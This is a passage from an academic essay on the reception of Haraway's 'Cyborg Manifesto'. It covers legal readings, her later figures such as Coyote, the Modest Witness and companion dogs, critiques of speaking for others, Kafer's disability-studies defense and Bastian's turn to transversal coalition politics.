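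O'Gieblyn concludes that the tools Haraway wanted feminists to seize were stories, and that the essay lasts because it encourages wild speculation. The interview gives this some support. Csicsery-Ronay reports that Haraway describes science fiction there as a source of critical "alterity", a way of seeing that the world could be different. Penley's slash fans did something similar when they rewrote a television series to suit themselves, but they needed a photocopier and a mailing list as well as stories.

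Lawyers have found more practical uses for the essay. Turnbull (2025), in *The Salience of the “Cyborg Manifesto”*, values the cyborg because it disregards the division between public and private life, on which much Western law depends. She thinks the cyborg also suits harms that spread across networks. For example, the design of a ride-hailing app can make a sexual assault easier, and another platform can then extend the harm, so a remedy aimed at one company may miss part of it.

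Turnbull's main case is *Douez v. Facebook* (2017). Deborah Douez, of British Columbia, alleged that Facebook had used her name and image without her consent. Facebook's terms of service required her to sue in California, but the Supreme Court of Canada refused to enforce that requirement, partly because staying offline "may not be a real choice in the Internet era". The court recognized that people cannot simply opt out of a technology, which is close to Haraway's point, although nothing in Turnbull's account suggests that the judges took it from her. Turnbull thinks the cyborg needs a "reboot" that would include more people and credit the Indigenous storytelling traditions she sees behind Haraway's method.

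Bak McKenna and Henningsen (2025), in *Cojoining the Witch and the Cyborg in Feminist Theory*, apply the figure of the cyborg to the law on gender-related violence. They look to the cyborg for "everyday resistance" from within existing power relations, which is close to what Ross hoped to find among hackers and office workers. For economic structures and the spread of capital into every part of life, they turn mainly to the witch. This is an odd choice, given how much of the Manifesto is about wages and insecure jobs.

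## Did adding other figures solve the problem?

Haraway began adding figures in the postscript, "The Actors Are Cyborg, Nature Is Coyote, and the Geography Is Elsewhere." On its first page, in a passage Bastian quotes, she asks for a way to think about action in social worlds "where actors fit oddly, at best," into the old categories of the human, the natural and the constructed. On the next page she writes that a self has many sides that matter at once and do not fit into "isomorphic slots or cumulative lists". So adding up "Malaysian", "woman" and "worker" would not fully describe the person in the chip factory.

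Haraway (1992), in *The Promises of Monsters*, develops all three parts of the title. One of her actors that fit oddly is HAM, a chimpanzee with implanted sensors whom the US space program sent on a short flight to the edge of space in January 1961. He was an animal wired into a machine and doing an astronaut's job. His name was an acronym for the Holloman Aero-Medical laboratory. Officials called him number 65 until he came back alive, because they did not want the public to worry about the death of a named astronaut.

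Coyote is a trickster in the stories of many Native American peoples. Haraway uses him to represent a world that acts in ways people do not control. She writes that nature "is made, as both fiction and fact", and that humans are only some of its makers. One of her examples is the immune system. Immune cells exist, but textbooks and magazines of the 1980s drew them as an army defending a fortress, and *National Geographic* called its version "Cell Wars". The immunologist Niels Jerne had already proposed a different picture in the early 1970s, in work that won him a Nobel Prize. In his theory, antibodies constantly react to one another, so the system is active even without an invader. Scientists choose between such pictures, but how the cells behave limits which ones they can choose.

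If nature was never an untouched garden, nobody can return to it, so Haraway writes that the place to go is "not 'back' to nature, but elsewhere". By "elsewhere" she means a different way of living that people can so far only imagine, as science fiction does, but might still build here. This is vague, and Bastian remarks that Haraway comes no closer to describing a community of cyborgs.

The postscript's title is also awkward, because in it Haraway calls the actors cyborg, apparently all of them, a few pages after promising to be more careful about calling other people cyborgs. She had second thoughts by 1999, when she told Markussen and colleagues that she sometimes ended up calling all her figures cyborgs but considered it "a bad idea", and preferred to demote the cyborg to "one of the littermates".

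### Who speaks for the jaguar?

Having several figures makes it less likely that one image will stand for everybody, but an author with ten images can still choose one for a factory worker without asking her. The 1992 essay gives a better answer to the charge of imperializing, and it has little to do with the number of figures.

Haraway starts from a question that Joe Kane, a travel writer, asked while reviewing a book about the Amazon, "Who speaks for the jaguar?" She cared about jaguars, but the question reminded her of one that opponents of abortion ask, "Who speaks for the fetus?" In both cases the spokesperson has a client who can never object, and the people closest to the client, whether forest peoples or a pregnant woman, come to look like a threat to it. Haraway calls this "representation" and prefers "articulation", in which people join with others who have claims of their own and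 can refuse.

Her main example is a May 1990 meeting in Iquitos, Peru, where the coordinating body for the Indigenous peoples of the Amazon brought together forest peoples, environmental groups and the press. They argued about debt-for-nature swaps, which reduce a country's foreign debt in return for conservation. Banks, governments and conservation groups had negotiated these swaps, some of which had left Indigenous groups worse off. The forest peoples proposed swapping debt for territory under Indigenous control. Outside environmentalists would still help plan the conservation, but would no longer decide on behalf of the people who lived there.

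Haraway then says that she and people like her are the ones telling this story about articulation, and that they have a responsibility to find out whether Amazonians "might wish to connect" with it. She had not raised this question about the women making chips.

A 1987 protest in Nevada shows the difference even better. Haraway joined an anti-nuclear action at the federal test site there, in an affinity group called the Surrogate Others. The group built a sixteen-foot worm out of flowered polyester and laid it under the barbed wire so that people could crawl through it onto the land where police would arrest them. The demonstrators carried written permits from the Western Shoshone National Council, which had begun issuing them in 1986 as part of a coalition for Indigenous land rights and against nuclear weapons. An 1863 treaty had recognized the Western Shoshone's title to the land, and in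 1979 the council had refused to sell it to the government for 15 cents an acre.

The Manifesto had joined its protesters to its factory workers with an "and" that Schueller found empty. In Nevada the two sides had dealings with each other. The council gave the protesters a legal argument for being on the land, and the protesters treated the council as its rightful owner. Haraway also points out that a brief, safe arrest at a demonstration is quite different from the way most people in the United States go to jail, especially poor people and people of color. She had said nothing like that about the dancers in Santa Rita. (She was "not unduly impressed" with the power of the Nevada action, worm included.)

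But the problem returns at the end of the essay, where Haraway discusses Lynn Randolph's painting of the cyborg at the keyboard. She writes that the woman in it, "a young Chinese student", stands for "that which is human, the universal, the generic". She then lists a dozen things the woman embodies at once, including engineer, spiritual guide and communications technology.

Haraway had a reason for this. Earlier in the essay she complains that Western images have never let people of color "represent humanity", and a Chinese woman in that role reverses the custom. But the essay doesn't name or quote the model, a sociology student, and it is a lot to expect one person to represent the whole species. Haraway in effect corrected herself when she later told Nakamura that the painting showed a particular person.

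### Coyote, the witness and the dogs

Coyote raises a different problem, because Haraway took him from Native American people, whereas she had imposed her own image on the factory workers. She acknowledged this in 1999, when she told Markussen and colleagues that her use of Coyote was marked by white, middle-class feminists' appropriation of Native American symbols, "about which one must be very suspicious". But she did not want to forbid such borrowing. She said that figures travel, and she saw no reason why Anglo-American symbols should become global while Native American ones had to stay local. She also pointed out that the Navajo Coyote often does distressing things, so he makes a poor mascot.

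This is a reasonable defense of symbols moving between cultures. It is a less convincing defense of the person who takes them, because Haraway does not mention asking anyone who tells Coyote stories what they thought, although she had a signed permit when she crossed Shoshone land in Nevada.

The Modest Witness, a figure from Haraway's 1997 book, comes closer to solving the problem because it represents people like Haraway. Bastian traces the name to Robert Boyle, the seventeenth-century experimenter, whose ideal scientist reported results as if he had no personal stake in them. The less he appeared in his account, the more readily others accepted it as fact. Haraway's witness still has to tell the truth, but also has to appear in the account as someone "suspicious, implicated, knowing, ignorant, worried and hopeful". If such a witness wrote about a chip factory, she would have to say what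 she gained from cheap chips and how she knew what the workers wanted. She could still misunderstand the workers, but her mistakes would be easier to find.

By 2003 Haraway was writing about companion species, mainly dogs and the people who live with them. She announced that cyborgs could no longer do "the work of a proper herding dog", by which she meant gathering up the threads of an inquiry. She had already explained the attraction to Markussen and colleagues. Dogs live closely with humans without being a mirror for them, and they are vulnerable to human cruelty and stupidity, so anyone who keeps one has to think about ethics. (She also objected to people who treat grown dogs as children.)

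The figure of the dog does not imperialize the factory worker, but mostly because it no longer includes her. Like the jaguar, a dog cannot dispute what a theorist writes about it. Haraway answers, in a line Bastian quotes from the 2003 book, that nobody can fully know the other or the self and that people "must ask in respect" who is emerging in the relationship. This is good advice for a dog trainer and would also have been good advice for Haraway when she wrote the Manifesto.

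### Kafer's case for keeping the cyborg

Kafer doubts that a new figure would be any safer. Other scholars have proposed replacing the cyborg with the vampire or the grotesque, but she replies that these also create problems for disability studies. Disabled people have good reason to be especially wary of the monstrous. The Manifesto mentions conjoined twins among the monsters of early modern France, and Haraway later put monsters in the title of her 1992 essay. The dogs are not neutral either, because Haraway writes about agility competitions, which, as Kafer notes, require able-bodied dogs, if not able-bodied humans.

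Kafer would rather keep the cyborg, partly because people have argued about it for so long. Women of color, queer theorists and others have spent decades finding its faults and putting it to new uses. *The Transgender Studies Reader*, for example, includes the Manifesto even though that essay never explicitly discusses trans people. A replacement would lack that history, and nobody would have found its faults yet. This seems right, and it counts against the hope that a family of figures would be less imperializing just because it was larger.

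Kafer also thinks readers have used only part of the cyborg. The Manifesto joined humans with animals as well as with machines, so its cyborg could already include the dogs. She cites Rod Michalko, a blind sociologist who wrote that his sense of where his body ended shifted when he worked with his guide dog, Smokie. She also cites the filmmaker Loree Erickson, who writes that she and her personal attendant function "as a self and as a unit". Michalko and Erickson were describing their own lives, and Kafer wants theorists to find out what people like them make of the word "cyborg", a step Haraway had skipped.

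The cyborg's military past can be useful too, because it can prompt people to look for military connections that few would seek if the figure were Coyote. Kafer describes a powered exoskeleton that lets some paralyzed people walk. The manufacturer based the device on a design it had licensed to Lockheed Martin, an arms company, to help soldiers carry heavy weapons.

Haraway had once taken a similar view. In a book-length interview published in 2000, which Kafer quotes, she told Thyrza Nichols Goodeve that she did not "walk away when a term gets dirty" and that the cyborg still had a great deal of potential. Three years later, she replaced the cyborg with the figure of the dog.

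### Rooting and shifting

Bastian turns to transversalism to work out how the cyborg's neglected theory of coalition might operate in practice. Transversalism is a way of building alliances that Nira Yuval-Davis and Cynthia Cockburn described after studying women's peace groups. These groups form around "what we want to achieve" and do not require members to share an identity.

One of Yuval-Davis's examples is Women in Black, a feminist peace group. Each woman at a meeting stays rooted in her own membership and identity, then tries to shift so that she can have a real exchange with women whose membership and identity differ from hers. Suppose an Israeli woman and a Palestinian woman are planning a vigil. The Israeli woman can keep her own view of the conflict while she tries to understand how a checkpoint looks to the Palestinian woman. Neither woman should expect the other to speak for all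 Israelis or all Palestinians.

Cockburn studied similar groups in Northern Ireland, Bosnia, and Israel and Palestine. She found that the alliances worked well only when members openly recognized that the conflict had not put them all in the same ethical position. Members also needed clear agendas and fair procedures. They did not have to be friends, and Cockburn calls friendship "the last resort of an alliance".

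This would have improved Haraway's example a good deal. The protester would start from her own position, with its advantages, and try to see a plant closure as the woman on the assembly line might see it, without assuming that one worker speaks for Asia. The worker would do the same from her side, and might decide against the alliance. The two women would need to be in contact to do this, but the Manifesto only mentions them in the same sentence.

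Bastian says that transversalism uses ideas of identity very similar to Haraway's, but she does not show that the peace groups got them from Haraway. If women in Belfast could learn to practice transversalism without the cyborg, a skeptic might ask what the cyborg adds. Bastian answers that the work is painful and never finished. She quotes the singer and civil rights activist Bernice Johnson Reagon, who said of coalitions, "Most of the time you feel threatened to the core". Haraway's playfulness may help people keep going, which is a plausible role for the cyborg, though a smaller one than it has in the Manifesto.

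Yuval-Davis adds that transversal politics is not always possible, because some interests cannot be reconciled. A worker who needs the plant to stay open and a protester who wants it shut may understand each other well and still be unable to agree.
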